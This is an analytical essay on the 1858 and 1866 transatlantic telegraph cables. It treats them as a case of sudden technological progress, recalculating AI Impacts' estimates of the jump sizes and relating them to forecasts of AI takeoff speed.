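# The transatlantic telegraph as a case of sudden progress, and what it says about AI takeoff

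## The Atlantic cables and the question they were used to answer

In August 1858, and again in July 1866, a transatlantic telegraph cable cut the time for sending a short message between Europe and North America from more than a week to hours or minutes. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* equates the two jumps to 2,085 and 1,335 years of progress at the earlier rates.

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of artificial intelligence, wanted to know whether advanced AI would arrive abruptly or gradually. Nobody can observe that in advance, so its researchers looked for abrupt progress in other technologies. The Atlantic telegraph cable was one of the largest jumps they found.

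### AI takeoff and its speed

Researchers use "AI takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or in which it transforms the economy. A fast takeoff is abrupt and leaves people little time to respond. In a slow takeoff, large effects build up visibly beforehand.

People draw the line between slow and fast takeoff in different places. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definitions AI Impacts summarises, calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wanted a test that economic statistics could settle. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff by this definition would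 be very quick, since a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% in ordinary times. It could be over in a few years, which Bostrom would class as moderate. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to using output as the measure because the world economy might stay on trend right up to a sudden end.

The speed matters because it determines how much anyone can learn from mistakes. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, uses the example of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules. Developers can now find a jailbreak and patch it in the next version, and they could keep doing this in a slow takeoff. In a fast one, they might have to fix every such flaw before release, because the system could soon become too powerful to modify safely.

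### Why AI Impacts collected sudden jumps

One way to guess at the speed is to treat AI as a member of a set of past cases, its reference class, and ask how often an abrupt jump occurred in that set. That frequency, the base rate, gives a starting estimate, which evidence about AI itself can then raise or lower. AI Impacts (2015) describes its study of past technologies as a baseline of this kind, and also hoped to learn what circumstances tend to accompany a jump.

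The project's first example was the atomic bomb. In *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, Grace (2015) wrote that a given weight of explosive could blow up one tree stump in the year 800 and a little over three by the 1930s. A decade later the figure was about nine thousand stumps, or some 6,000 years of progress in one step. Katja Grace, who wrote for AI Impacts, cared about such jumps because they affect how well people can forecast AI. If AI improves through existing processes as they continue, a forecaster can extrapolate from the performance of AI systems or the rate at which machines replace workers. If AI arrives in a jump, those indicators are much less useful, so the question of abruptness comes before most other questions about timing.

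By August 2015 the project had only two examples it considered good, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and it decided to pay for more. *Introducing research bounties* (Grace, 2015) announced the offer, and AI Impacts (2015) set the terms, which were $50 to $500 for a paragraph describing a case, with sources. The ideal example was a change of more than twenty times normal annual progress, in less than a year, on a measure that covered a broad category of things. The offer closed in November 2016. *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* (Hsu, 2015) reported that the project's founders came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, and that some of its money came from Elon Musk through the Future of Life Institute.

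AI Impacts calls a jump in progress a discontinuity if it came at least ten years earlier than the previous trend implied, and a large one if it came at least a hundred years early. By April 2020 the researchers had examined 37 trends, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reported ten events that were both large and clear departures from an established trend. The researchers had mostly picked trends that looked likely to contain a jump, which biases this base rate upward, so AI Impacts treats it as a loose upper bound.

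### The Atlantic before the cable

In the early 1850s a steamship needed about ten days to bring urgent news from England to New York. If the ship stopped at Halifax, Nova Scotia, the news could be telegraphed overland from there, which saved a day or two. Businesses and news agencies paid well for the head start, according to *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable*, a scholarly history. The historian Cookson, in *The Transatlantic Telegraph Cable*, puts the time at perhaps twelve days by the best combination of telegraph and steamer.

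The telegraph was already common on land. The United States had 12,000 miles of wire by 1850, according to PBS's *How the Early Cable Was Used*, up from a single forty-mile line a few years before. Cables could also cross short stretches of sea. The English entrepreneur John Watkins Brett and his brother laid a cable to France in 1850 that soon broke, but their 1851 replacement worked. But an Atlantic cable would have to run for nearly 2,000 miles, more than six times the length of any existing cable, and through deeper water than anyone had tried.

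Cyrus Field, who decided to try to lay a cable across the Atlantic, knew almost nothing about telegraphy. He had made a fortune in the New York paper business by the age of 34. In January 1854 he met Frederic Gisborne, a bankrupt engineer who wanted to build a line across Newfoundland to bring news from Europe another day sooner. Field looked at his globe and wondered why the line should stop at Newfoundland. He wrote to the oceanographer Matthew Maury and to Samuel Morse, who both encouraged him, though neither had real experience with submarine cables.

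Raising the money took up much of the next twelve years. Field's New York partners had hoped to pay for everything themselves, but a working line as far as St. John's, on Newfoundland's east coast, cost $1 million of the $1.5 million they had put up, according to *Cabot Strait Cable and 1857-58 Atlantic Cables*. So Field went to Britain, where he and Brett registered the Atlantic Telegraph Company in October 1856 and offered 350 shares at £1,000 each. British investors took theirs within weeks, with Liverpool cotton traders the most eager. Field had reserved 88 shares for the United States but found buyers for only 27. He took the rest himself, which made him the largest single investor. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel reportedly thought a proper job would cost about £2 million, which was very close to the eventual total.

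### Five breaks and a few weeks of service, 1857–1858

The company promised investors a working cable by the summer of 1857, less than a year after its founding. Brett later blamed this rush for many of the troubles that followed, and said Field had insisted on it.

Two borrowed warships, HMS *Agamemnon* and USS *Niagara*, each carried half the cable because neither could hold all of it. They started from Ireland in August 1857. The cable broke on the first day and the crew recovered it, but it broke again in water about two miles deep, and some 300 miles of it were lost. The next June, the plan was for the ships to meet in mid-ocean, join the two halves and steam apart. A gale nearly capsized the *Agamemnon* on the way out. After the ships joined the halves, the cable failed three times in four days, the last time with about 250 miles on the seabed.

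William Brown, a Liverpool banker who had been the board's first chairman, then wanted to sell the remaining cable for whatever it would fetch and wind up the company. Field, backed by Brett and a few others, argued that the cable would not survive another winter in storage and that the two navies were unlikely to lend their ships for a third summer. His side won the vote, according to *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable*, and the ships went out again with little expectation of success. On 5 August 1858 the company had an unbroken wire from Valentia in Ireland to Trinity Bay in Newfoundland. Its shares rose from £340 to over £900 overnight.

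On 16 August the operators at Valentia began sending a message of congratulation from Queen Victoria to President James Buchanan. The message was 98 or 99 words long, depending on the count, and nearly every popular account gives its transmission time as sixteen hours or a little more. AI Impacts repeats a figure of sixteen and a half hours but warns that it did not thoroughly vet its data, so the figure is worth checking.

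The sixteen-hour figure does not hold up well as a measure of speed. The company's secretary, George Saward, wrote to *The Times* the next day, and the Colonist, a New Zealand newspaper, reprinted his letter that November in *The Atlantic Telegraph*. Saward reported that Newfoundland had received the Queen's 99 words in 67 minutes and had sent 38 words back in 22 minutes. He had shareholders to reassure, so his report deserves some suspicion. But *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable*, which draws on the journal of an operator at Valentia, also concludes that the real sending time was far less than sixteen hours. The company's electrician, Wildman Whitehouse, had sent a crew into the harbour to haul up the cable and look for a fault, which interrupted the message partway through. Others say that sixteen hours was the time taken by the copy that Newfoundland sent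 back for checking.

Sixteen and a half hours works out at ten minutes a word, while Saward's figure gives about 40 seconds a word, some fifteen times faster. AI Impacts uses a 140-character message as its standard, and Gresser (2023), in *PPI's Trade Fact of the Week*, counts 657 characters in the Queen's message. At a steady rate, the standard message would have taken about three and a half hours on the popular account and about a quarter of an hour on Saward's, both far less than ten days.

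The cable was failing the whole time it was in use. Whitehouse, a surgeon by training, had designed five-foot induction coils to drive signals through it at thousands of volts, and the coils most likely worsened existing flaws in the insulation. His receivers hardly worked, and the station came to depend on a far more sensitive instrument by the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. The board dismissed Whitehouse on 17 August. Thomson kept the line going for about two more weeks, long enough for the British government to use it to cancel the sailing of two regiments from Canada, which saved about £50,000. After 1 September only isolated words got through. The cable had worked for roughly four weeks after its landing, though AI Impacts gives six, and the company never opened it to the public.

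### The *Great Eastern* and the permanent cable, 1865–1866

For the next eight years, news crossed the Atlantic by ship again. Steamers passing Cape Race in Newfoundland threw barrels of dispatches overboard, and a boat picked them up so operators could telegraph the contents onward.

Field kept trying to revive the company, but the public had lost confidence in it, and he didn't raise the capital for another attempt until 1864, with help from the businessmen Thomas Brassey and John Pender. The new cable was nearly twice as heavy as the old one and had almost three times as much copper in its core, which helped reduce the blurring of signals over long distances. One ship, Brunel's *Great Eastern*, could now carry all of it. The ship was so much larger than other vessels that AI Impacts counts it as a jump of around 400 years in ship size, assuming exponential growth.

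The *Great Eastern* set out from Ireland in July 1865. On 2 August, after 1,062 nautical miles, the cable snapped near the stern and the end sank. Field went back to investors. The company tried to issue new shares, but this was unlawful, according to the chapter summary in *History of the Atlantic Telegraph*, so Field and his allies formed a second company, the Anglo-American Telegraph Company, to raise the money. The *Great Eastern* left Ireland with a new cable on 13 July 1866 and reached Heart's Content, Newfoundland, on 27 July. The crew then returned to mid-ocean to look for the 1865 cable and cast the grapnel thirty times before they recovered it. In September they completed it to Newfoundland, which made two working lines. Europe and North America have had a cable connection ever since.

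The speed of the 1866 cable is usually given as eight words a minute. That is eighty times as fast as the ten minutes a word that some writers use for 1858, but only five or six times as fast as Saward's rate. The size of the second jump, in 1866, therefore depends on which earlier rate is used.

PBS gives the opening price for a message as ten dollars a word with a minimum of ten words, so the cheapest message cost $100, or about ten weeks' pay for a skilled workman. Scientific American's *Cost to Message London Is "Exorbitant"*, a customer's complaint from that August, gives the published tariff as £20 for twenty words. The magazine had to pay £24, or $120 in gold, because the office charged extra for the date. Both sources put the minimum charge at about $100, but they disagree on whether it bought ten words or twenty. The complaint is probably the better evidence because it reports a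 bill from the time.

At these prices the line mostly served governments and large businesses, and it was idle for most of the day. It carried 2,772 commercial messages in three months of 1867, about 5% of its capacity. The operators then halved the price, and daily revenue rose from $2,500 to $2,800.

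## How the size of the two jumps was calculated

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years progress at the old rate would have taken to reach the new record. This requires a list of past records and a guess about the shape of the trend through them. The guess matters a great deal for the telegraph. On AI Impacts' data, assuming a straight line instead of steady percentage growth makes the 1858 jump ten times larger and the 1866 jump about a hundred times larger.

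### The list of records

The metric is the average speed, in knots, at which a 140-character message could cross the Atlantic. AI Impacts calls the choice of 140 characters somewhat arbitrary. A system counts if it existed and could have carried such a message, even if nobody sent one that long. Using speed instead of days at sea makes ships to Halifax comparable with ships to New York, which sailed a longer route. For a cable, the speed is the distance across divided by the time needed to send the whole message, not the speed of a single pulse along the wire.

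The researchers then looked for the fastest system at each date. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets a cautious rule for uncertain records. If a figure is between 10 and 12, the researchers enter 10, and if an advance came between 2010 and 2015, they date it to 2015.

Until 1858, messages crossed the Atlantic on the same ships as passengers, so the ship records come from a companion study, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel*. For 1841 to 1909, the study uses Wikipedia's list of winners of the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the passenger liner with the fastest crossing in regular service. Shipping lines wanted the title, so the records come close together and the list is probably fairly complete, though some other kind of vessel may have been faster.

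The data for earlier centuries are much worse. The researchers searched a database of more than 36,000 slave-ship voyages and found only three record crossings between Columbus and 1841. All three were so much faster than the other voyages that the researchers suspected errors or unusual ships. They therefore looked for jumps in message speed only in 1492–1493 and 1841–1928, and used the slave-ship data just as a guide to the long-term trend.

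### From records to years

For each new record, the researchers choose a stretch of earlier records and judge whether it looks linear (a fixed gain each year) or exponential (a fixed percentage gain each year). They don't usually search for a better-fitting curve. They tend to call the trend linear if the records don't bend upward, and to favor exponential if the shape is unclear.

The rate of progress is the average between the first and last records in that stretch, so the records in between have no effect on it. The size of a jump on a linear trend is then:

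(new record − last record) ÷ yearly gain − years elapsed since the last record

On an exponential trend, it is:

ln(new record ÷ last record) ÷ yearly log growth − years elapsed since the last record

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which turns growth by a constant percentage into a straight line. The yearly log growth is ln(last record ÷ first record) divided by the number of years between those two records.

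AI Impacts gives a made-up example of the linear case. Progress had been two units a year, the last record was 600 units five years ago, and a new development reaches 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. Subtracting the elapsed years means that a technology that stands still for a century and then makes up all the missing progress at once doesn't count as a discontinuity.

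### The 1858 cable

The trend before the cable consists of twelve record steamship crossings, from Cunard's *Britannia* in August 1841, at 10.98 knots, to the *Persia* in August 1856, at 14.15 knots. The record rose by 3.17 knots in fifteen years, or about 0.211 knots a year.

AI Impacts puts the speed of the 1858 cable at about 455 knots. This fits the popular account of the Queen's message, according to which 140 characters would have taken about three and a half hours to cross some 1,600 nautical miles. The cable was therefore 441 knots faster than the *Persia*. At 0.211 knots a year, steamships would have needed about 2,085 years to gain that much. Subtracting the two years since the *Persia*'s record gives a jump of roughly 2,083 years, close to the published figure of 2,085.

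With the exponential formula, the same data give a much smaller jump of about 203 years. The steamship records grew by about 1.7% a year, and at that pace ships would have matched the cable after about 205 years.

The twelve records don't show whether progress was linear or exponential. In July 1849, about halfway through the period, the straight line gives 12.7 knots and the exponential curve gives 12.6, while the actual record was 12.4. The two diverge only later. In *Description vs simulated prediction*, Korzekwa (2020), one of the project's main researchers, argues that nobody could have known whether steamship progress was linear or exponential when the telegraph arrived, but that later crossings showed it was linear. The data support him well. Extended from 1856 to September 1909, the straight line reaches 25.4 knots and the exponential curve reaches 34.7. The liner *Mauretania* set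 a record of 26.06 knots that month.

Whether 2,083 years is the right answer depends on the question. Korzekwa distinguishes two questions that the project's own researchers had sometimes confused. The first is how progress actually happened, and it makes sense to answer that using everything known today, including the later steamships. The second is how wrong a forecaster at the time would have been. Korzekwa thinks steamship progress would have looked exponential to that forecaster, which would have made the error much smaller. On AI Impacts' data, it would have been about two centuries.

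The project mostly chose description because descriptions are easier for other researchers to reuse and to compare across technologies. Simulating a forecast also means deciding what an imaginary forecaster knew and believed, which Korzekwa considered too subjective to check easily. Description is a reasonable choice for a history of technology, but the smaller number is probably more useful to someone who wants to know how badly trend extrapolation can fail, because a forecaster of AI doesn't have the later data either.

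AI Impacts also averaged the linear and exponential results for both cables, giving the linear trend a weight of 0.65 and the exponential trend 0.35. For the 1858 cable, their data lists a weighted average of about 1,425 years (0.65 × 2,083 + 0.35 × 203). They also calculated a geometric average, which is less affected by very large numbers, and got 923 years. The published sizes use whichever trend has more than half the weight, so the main page shows only the linear result.

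The choice of curve may also affect the results for other trends in the study. Grace reports that the researchers switched between linear and exponential curves for ten trends, and all ten contained discontinuities. Trends that kept one shape throughout were about half as likely to contain one. Perhaps irregular trends jump more often, but using the wrong curve will also produce apparent jumps where a better curve would have predicted the change.

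### The 1866 cable

AI Impacts puts the 1866 cable at 35,381 knots, about 78 times as fast as the 1858 cable. The trend for this jump begins with the *Britannia* in 1841, as before, but ends with the 1858 cable instead of the *Persia*. Speed rose by 444 knots over those seventeen years, or 26.12 knots a year. The 1866 cable added 34,926 knots, or about 1,337 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the eight years between the cables leaves 1,329 years, while the published figure is 1,335.

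The rate of 26 knots a year spreads the gain since 1841 evenly over seventeen years. Speed never grew at that rate, because over 99% of the gain came from the 1858 cable.

An exponential trend through the same two points grows by about 24% a year. At that rate, a 78-fold improvement takes twenty years. Eight of those years had already passed, so the second jump equals about 12 years of progress, just over the project's ten-year threshold. With the same 0.35 weight on the exponential trend, the blended figure is 868 years and the geometric average is 254 years.

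The trend starts in 1841 because of how AI Impacts decides when a new trend has begun. When progress seems to have sped up, the researchers generally start a new trend only at the third point, because they don't assume the faster pace will last until there have been two jumps in a row. Without this rule, they might have treated the gain from the *Persia* to the first cable, about 222 knots a year, as the new trend. Measured against that rate, the 1866 cable would have been only about 149 years ahead.

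Whether later cables count as a jump depends on when the trend starts. Atlantic Cable's *Cable Signalling Speed and Traffic Capacity* gives six to eight words a minute for the 1866 cable and 40 for long cables with automatic transmitters in 1898. If eight words a minute corresponds to 35,381 knots, the improvement by 1898 was worth about 32 years of progress at the average rate between 1858 and 1866. About 32 years had passed, so the faster cables matched that trend. If the trend still started in 1841, they would have been a jump of about 68 years.

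Korzekwa uses the 1866 cable as an example of a result that can mislead. The first cable worked very badly, while the second performed about as well as a typical good telegraph cable of its day. A forecaster in the early 1860s would have asked how long it would take to get a normal cable working, or when somebody would pay for another expedition. A line drawn through the speeds of several steamships and one failing cable would have been a poor substitute for those questions, though Korzekwa thinks it might still have deserved some attention. He accepts the line, and the large jump it implies, as a description of what happened.

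### Other ways to treat the first cable

The size of the second jump depends heavily on whether the short-lived first cable counts. One could reasonably leave it out as a failed trial. The 1866 cable then has to be compared with ships, which were again carrying all the messages when it arrived.

One could also keep the first cable but correct its speed. George Saward, the company's secretary, reported a rate that works out to about one and a half words a minute. If eight words a minute in 1866 corresponds to 35,381 knots, Saward's rate corresponds to about 6,500 knots, not 455. The table applies the two formulas to AI Impacts' data under each of these assumptions.

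| Comparison | Last record and new record (knots) | Linear trend | Exponential trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1858 cable against ships | 14.15 and 455 | 2,083 years | 203 years |
| 1866 cable against a trend that includes the 1858 cable | 455 and 35,381 | 1,329 years | 12 years |
| 1866 cable against ships alone | 14.15 and 35,381 | about 167,000 years | about 450 years |
| 1858 cable at Saward's rate, against ships | 14.15 and 6,500 | about 30,700 years | about 360 years |
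| 1866 cable, with the 1858 cable at Saward's rate | 6,500 and 35,381 | about 68 years | no jump |

Leaving out the first cable makes the second jump over a hundred times larger on a linear trend, but the exact size depends on which ship records are included. The comparison with ships alone uses the *Persia*'s record of 1856, which the *Scotia* raised slightly in 1863, to 14.46 knots. Adding the *Scotia*'s crossing lowers the yearly gain and increases the jump from 167,000 years to about 223,000.

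Saward's rate makes the 1866 jump smaller. The second cable becomes a moderate discontinuity on a linear trend, and it comes a few years later than an exponential trend predicts. Saward's figure may be too high, but the sixteen-hour account is doubtful enough that 455 knots is probably too low. If 455 is too low, AI Impacts has understated the first jump and overstated the second.

### Why both cables count as robust and Columbus does not

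The second-largest published jump in message speed came from Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, which AI Impacts measures as 1,465 years ahead of the trend. In size, it ranks between the jumps from the 1858 and 1866 cables. Columbus's first voyage averaged 3.29 knots and his second averaged 5.8. The gain of about 2.5 knots is smaller than the one steamships made between 1841 and 1856, but it amounts to so many years of progress because the earlier trend was almost flat. That trend has only two points, an estimate of 2.72 knots for around the year 1000 and Columbus's first voyage.

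The published size for Columbus also comes from a different type of curve from the one used for the cables. The researchers gave the exponential trend a weight of 0.51 for Columbus, just enough to make its result the main figure. A linear trend gives about 2,170 years. Columbus's second voyage is a bigger jump than the 1858 telegraph if both are measured against linear trends or both against exponential ones.

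Few people would accept that ranking, and AI Impacts has a separate test for such cases. A researcher judges whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend, and calls it robust if it did. If the earlier data are sparse or noisy, many lines could fit them, so a new point that misses any one of those lines is less surprising. Grace made these judgments herself and required a larger jump where the trend was more ambiguous. She expected that more work might change one or two entries on the list of large robust discontinuities, but would have been surprised if it changed more than three.

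Columbus's voyages fail the test because two data points are too few for a trend and nobody had been trying to set a speed record. AI Impacts also doubts that technology had much to do with the improvement. Crossing times vary with the weather, and by the second voyage the crew had learned from the first and knew their destination.

The 1858 cable easily qualifies as sudden progress. Steamships had set twelve speed records in fifteen years, all between 11 and 14 knots, and the cable was 32 times as fast as the best of them. That put it over two hundred years ahead of the earlier trend, even if the trend is assumed to be exponential. A more accurate figure for the cable's speed would only make the jump larger.

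AI Impacts also judged the 1866 cable robust, but the case for it is weaker. Grace treated a similar pair of jumps differently. She counts the Pyramid of Djoser, which was far taller than any earlier structure, as robust. The Meidum Pyramid followed about forty years later and measures as a jump of over a thousand years, but she does not count it because it was unclear how the trend should continue after the first jump. Although the 1866 cable also came straight after a jump, the size of its own jump is a good reason to treat it differently from the Meidum Pyramid. It was 78 times as fast as the cable before it, while the Meidum Pyramid was only about one and a half times as tall as Djoser's. But the factor of 78 relies on the sixteen-hour account, and by Saward's figure the cable was only five or six times as fast.

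## Why message speed jumped when other measures did not

Telegraphs were faster than ships from the beginning, but for years this made no difference to the record for transatlantic message speed, because no cable crossed the ocean. When one did, the record jumped from the speed of a ship to the speed of a telegraph. This is a threshold effect, in which steady progress in one quantity, here range, causes a jump in another, here speed, once it passes a minimum.

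AI Impacts had expected its metric to make a jump more likely because the metric is narrow. It leaves out systems that work only on land or over short distances, such as the semaphore, a chain of signalling towers in sight of one another.

### The growing reach of undersea cables

The cable across the Strait of Dover, about 25 miles long, opened for business in November 1851. Its opening was delayed because the first length of cable was more than a kilometre too short and had to be extended, according to Herger (2024), in *Currency speculation around the opening of the telegraph between London and Paris*. Lines from England to Belgium and Ireland followed in 1853. In 1855, during the Crimean War, a 300-mile line crossed the Black Sea from Varna to Balaklava. The Atlantic cable of 1858 was nearly 2,000 miles long.

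The longest line grew twelvefold in the four years to 1855, or about 86% a year. At that rate, a 2,000-mile cable was due in 1858, the year it arrived. If length had instead grown by the same number of miles each year, a cable that long would not have been due until about 1880. The match with 1858 is probably luck, because the trend is based on only two lines, and the longer one had armour only near the shore.

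The speed was easier to forecast than the date. The Black Sea line carried at most five words a minute, and William Thomson argued in 1855 that an Atlantic line of similar thickness and six times the length would be 36 times slower. At that rate, about seven minutes a word, a 140-character message would take two and a half hours. Thomson was warning that the cable would not pay, but the message would still cross the Atlantic at about 640 knots, 45 times the speed of the fastest steamship.

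Better evidence came in the summer of 1857, when the two halves of the cable were aboard ships at Queenstown, Ireland. Thomson and Wildman Whitehouse, the company's electrician, connected them and sent signals through all 2,500 miles. Samuel Morse, who was there, wrote to his wife that the rate was twenty words in sixteen minutes, according to *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable*. This is 48 seconds a word, close to the 40 the company's secretary reported for the Queen's message a year later. People inside the project therefore had a fair idea of the speed before any cable reached the other side.

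In *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (2018), the economist Steinwender argues that even in 1866 nobody could have predicted when a transatlantic cable would start working. Few people still had confidence in the project, and the cable-laying ship's progress depended on the weather.

### The first Atlantic flight and the first long-range missile

Grace explains two later Atlantic records in a similar way. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. But early aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and a nonstop crossing was about 1,600 miles. By the time John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew nonstop across the Atlantic in 1919, aeroplanes had become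 much faster, and theirs averaged about four times the speed of the best liner.

A missile's range depends more directly on its speed. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must be going fast enough to reach its target when its engines stop. Grace estimates that the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, which alone was hundreds of years ahead of the trend for aircraft in the late 1950s. The Soviet R-7, first tested successfully in August 1957, was faster still. It cut the minimum time for delivering a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

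Grace thinks an observer could have predicted the missile jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and the physics of ballistic flight showed how fast a rocket had to go to cross an ocean. But the jump wasn't inevitable. If rockets had improved only as quickly as aircraft, they would have crossed the Atlantic later, when aircraft were already about as fast.

A longer cable carries signals more slowly, so the first Atlantic cable was very slow for a telegraph, though much faster than a ship. This left room for a second jump in speed in 1866, which the length of the cable can't explain.

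### Why a long cable is slow

An undersea cable of the 1850s was a copper wire coated in gutta-percha, a rubber-like tree gum, usually with iron wires around the outside. Hunt (2004), in *Lord Cable*, compares it to a long capacitor, a device that stores electric charge. When an operator pressed the key, the wire had to fill with charge before a steady current could flow. A bare wire on poles stores so little charge that the delay hardly matters. In a submarine cable, a sharp pulse arrived late and spread out, and it blurred into the next pulse if that one followed too soon.

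Thomson analysed the problem in 1854 with equations that Joseph Fourier had developed for heat. A pulse spreads along a cable much as heat spreads along an iron rod, only far more quickly. The delay before the current at the far end becomes detectable is proportional to the cable's total resistance times its total capacitance, which is its ability to store charge. If each mile has resistance r and capacitance c, then for a cable of L miles:

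delay ∝ rL × cL = rcL²

Doubling a cable's length makes the signal delay four times as long. A thicker wire has less resistance, which shortens the delay, but it is expensive. Thomson calculated that to match the speed of even the slow Black Sea line, an Atlantic cable would have to be six times as thick, with 36 times as much copper and gutta-percha per mile.

Whitehouse called this law "a fiction of the schools" and had measurements to support him. When he increased the length of wire from 498 miles to 1,020, the delay rose from 0.79 seconds to 1.42, which is less than double, while Thomson's law predicted about four times the delay. The maximum number of separate pulses the wire could carry in a given time fell from 350 to 270, while the law implied fewer than 90. Whitehouse also found that the delay grew when he sent current through three wires at once, so he concluded that a thicker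 conductor would increase the delay.

Thomson replied that the simple law holds only under certain conditions. The results also depend on how the operator applies the current and how the receiver detects it, and he argued that Whitehouse's batteries and instruments accounted for the discrepancy. On thickness, he correctly pointed out that three separately insulated wires store more charge than a single thick one, so Whitehouse hadn't tested a thick conductor.

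But Thomson also conceded that the Black Sea line was slow mainly because its operators had poor instruments and had adjusted them badly. With proper equipment, he now calculated, an Atlantic cable of ordinary thickness could carry a letter every 3.5 seconds, or nearly three words a minute. This was about twice the rate the company reported in 1858.

The company chose a thin conductor, with 107 pounds of copper per nautical mile. A committee of three, none of them a cable engineer, recommended the design after ten days. Charles Bright, the chief engineer, later said he had wanted 392 pounds. Whitehouse's theory gave the directors a reason to think the thin wire would be good enough, but money and the 1857 deadline would have pushed them toward it anyway. Thomson knew a thicker cable would carry messages faster, but thought the company might not be able to raise enough money for one.

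### What changed by 1866

The 1866 cable had almost three times as much copper in its core as the 1858 cable. If its capacitance was about the same, Thomson's formula implies that it could carry signals about three times as fast.

The quality of the copper mattered too. In 1857 Thomson found that wire from one manufacturer conducted nearly twice as well as wire from another, though everyone had assumed that all copper conducted equally well. The company began to require tests of the wire for its replacement cable, and Whitehouse reported that the wire that passed was 28 to 30% more conductive than average. If the copper in the 1866 cable was equally good, the two improvements together made it about four times as fast.

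More sensitive receivers also helped. Thomson's mirror galvanometer used a beam of light, reflected from a tiny mirror, as a weightless pointer. It could register very weak currents, so an operator could read a pulse without Whitehouse's high voltages. The station had also relied on it in 1858, but on a cable that was already failing.

These changes could plausibly explain the five- or sixfold improvement implied by the company secretary's figures, but they are much too small to explain the 78-fold improvement in AI Impacts' data.

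### Longer messages

The choice of a 140-character message also affects the result. A ship takes as long to carry one word as a whole book, while a telegraph operator has to send each word in turn. The table shows the 1858 jump recalculated for messages of other lengths, using the same steamship trend and the popular account's rate of ten minutes a word.

| Message sent by the 1858 cable | Sending time | Speed (knots) | Jump, linear trend | Jump, exponential trend |
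|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 10 minutes | 9,500 | about 45,000 years | about 380 years |
| 140 characters | 3.5 hours | 455 | 2,083 years | 203 years |
| The Queen's 98 words | 16.5 hours | 97 | about 390 years | about 110 years |
| About 670 words | 4.7 days | 14 | no jump | no jump |

The cable was tens of thousands of years ahead of the trend for a single word but had no speed advantage over a ship for a two-page message. Grace puts the break-even point at about 1,400 words because she compares the total time from New York to London. The ship's route was much longer than the cable's, so when speed is measured in knots, the ship matches the cable at a shorter message length.

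The break-even point also depends on the sending rate, which varied a good deal even within the first exchange of greetings. Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018) gives only ten hours for President Buchanan's 149-word reply, though it was about 50% longer than the Queen's message. The signals were weak, and operators had to confirm and repeat them. At Buchanan's rate, the jump for a 140-character message would be over 5,000 years. At the rate the company's secretary reported, a ship would have been faster than the cable only for messages longer than about 20,000 words.

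### Capacity instead of speed

Engineers often rate a communication line by its bandwidth-distance product, which is the data it carries per second multiplied by the distance. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no jump of more than ten years in this measure between 1840 and 2015, a period that includes both Atlantic cables.

Thomson's law suggests why the transatlantic cables wouldn't stand out on sending rate times length. If the rate falls with the square of the length, this product falls as a cable gets longer. The Black Sea line carried five words a minute over 300 miles, or 1,500 word-miles a minute. Three years later, the 1858 cable managed about 200 on the popular account, which is much worse, or about 3,000 on the secretary's, which is about twice as good. The 1866 cable, at eight words a minute, reached about 16,000, a clear improvement but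 a far smaller one than the gain in message speed.

The finding of no jump is weaker than it sounds. The researchers took their data from a published graph that shows only broad types of technology and omits many smaller improvements. They also assumed double-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself rises exponentially. Against an ordinary exponential trend, optical fibre is 27 years ahead, and two or three later developments may also be large jumps. The researchers think the missing data exaggerate the jump for fibre. Good coaxial cables and early, poor fibres probably differed by no more than a factor of two, or about six years of progress.

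AI Impacts used only linear and exponential trends for message speed, so the two results aren't quite comparable. A steeper curve can make almost any jump look smaller. In Grace's example, the *Great Eastern*'s lead in size shrinks from around 400 years to 11 or 13 if ship sizes were following a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date.

In January 2023 AI Impacts added a notice that its telecommunications page contains uncorrected errors, though it thinks the overall conclusion probably still holds. AI Impacts' separate data on Atlantic cable capacity also show no jump, but they start in 1956, so they can't show whether one occurred in 1858 or 1866.

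### The effect on markets

A price fits in a few words, so traders were among the people with the most to gain from fast, short messages. Steinwender used daily reports from the *New York Times* and the *Liverpool Mercury* to study cotton, the most important good traded between the United States and Britain. Her data cover 604 working days, from a year before the 1866 cable opened to a year after. The newspapers printed the date of the latest foreign prices, so she could tell how old the news was each day. On average it was 10.03 days old before the cable and 1.31 days old afterwards.

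The delay in news affected the cotton trade. At the end of September 1865, the price of cotton in Liverpool rose by 12% in two days. New York merchants didn't hear about it until 9 October, when a steamship brought the news. The New York price then jumped and exports rose.

After the cable opened, the average gap between Liverpool and New York cotton prices fell by 35%, from 2.56 to 1.65 pence per pound, and the variance of the gap fell by 93%. Average daily cotton exports from New York to Liverpool rose by 37%. Steinwender estimates that the gain in efficiency was worth about 8% of the annual value of American cotton exports, and that three-quarters of the gain came from the steadier price gap.

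Cotton prices were falling too, so the average gap shrank only from about 16% to 14% of the New York price. Steinwender measures the gap in pence because merchants paid most transport costs by weight, and she reports similar results with a proportional measure. The fall in variance is harder to attribute to falling prices.

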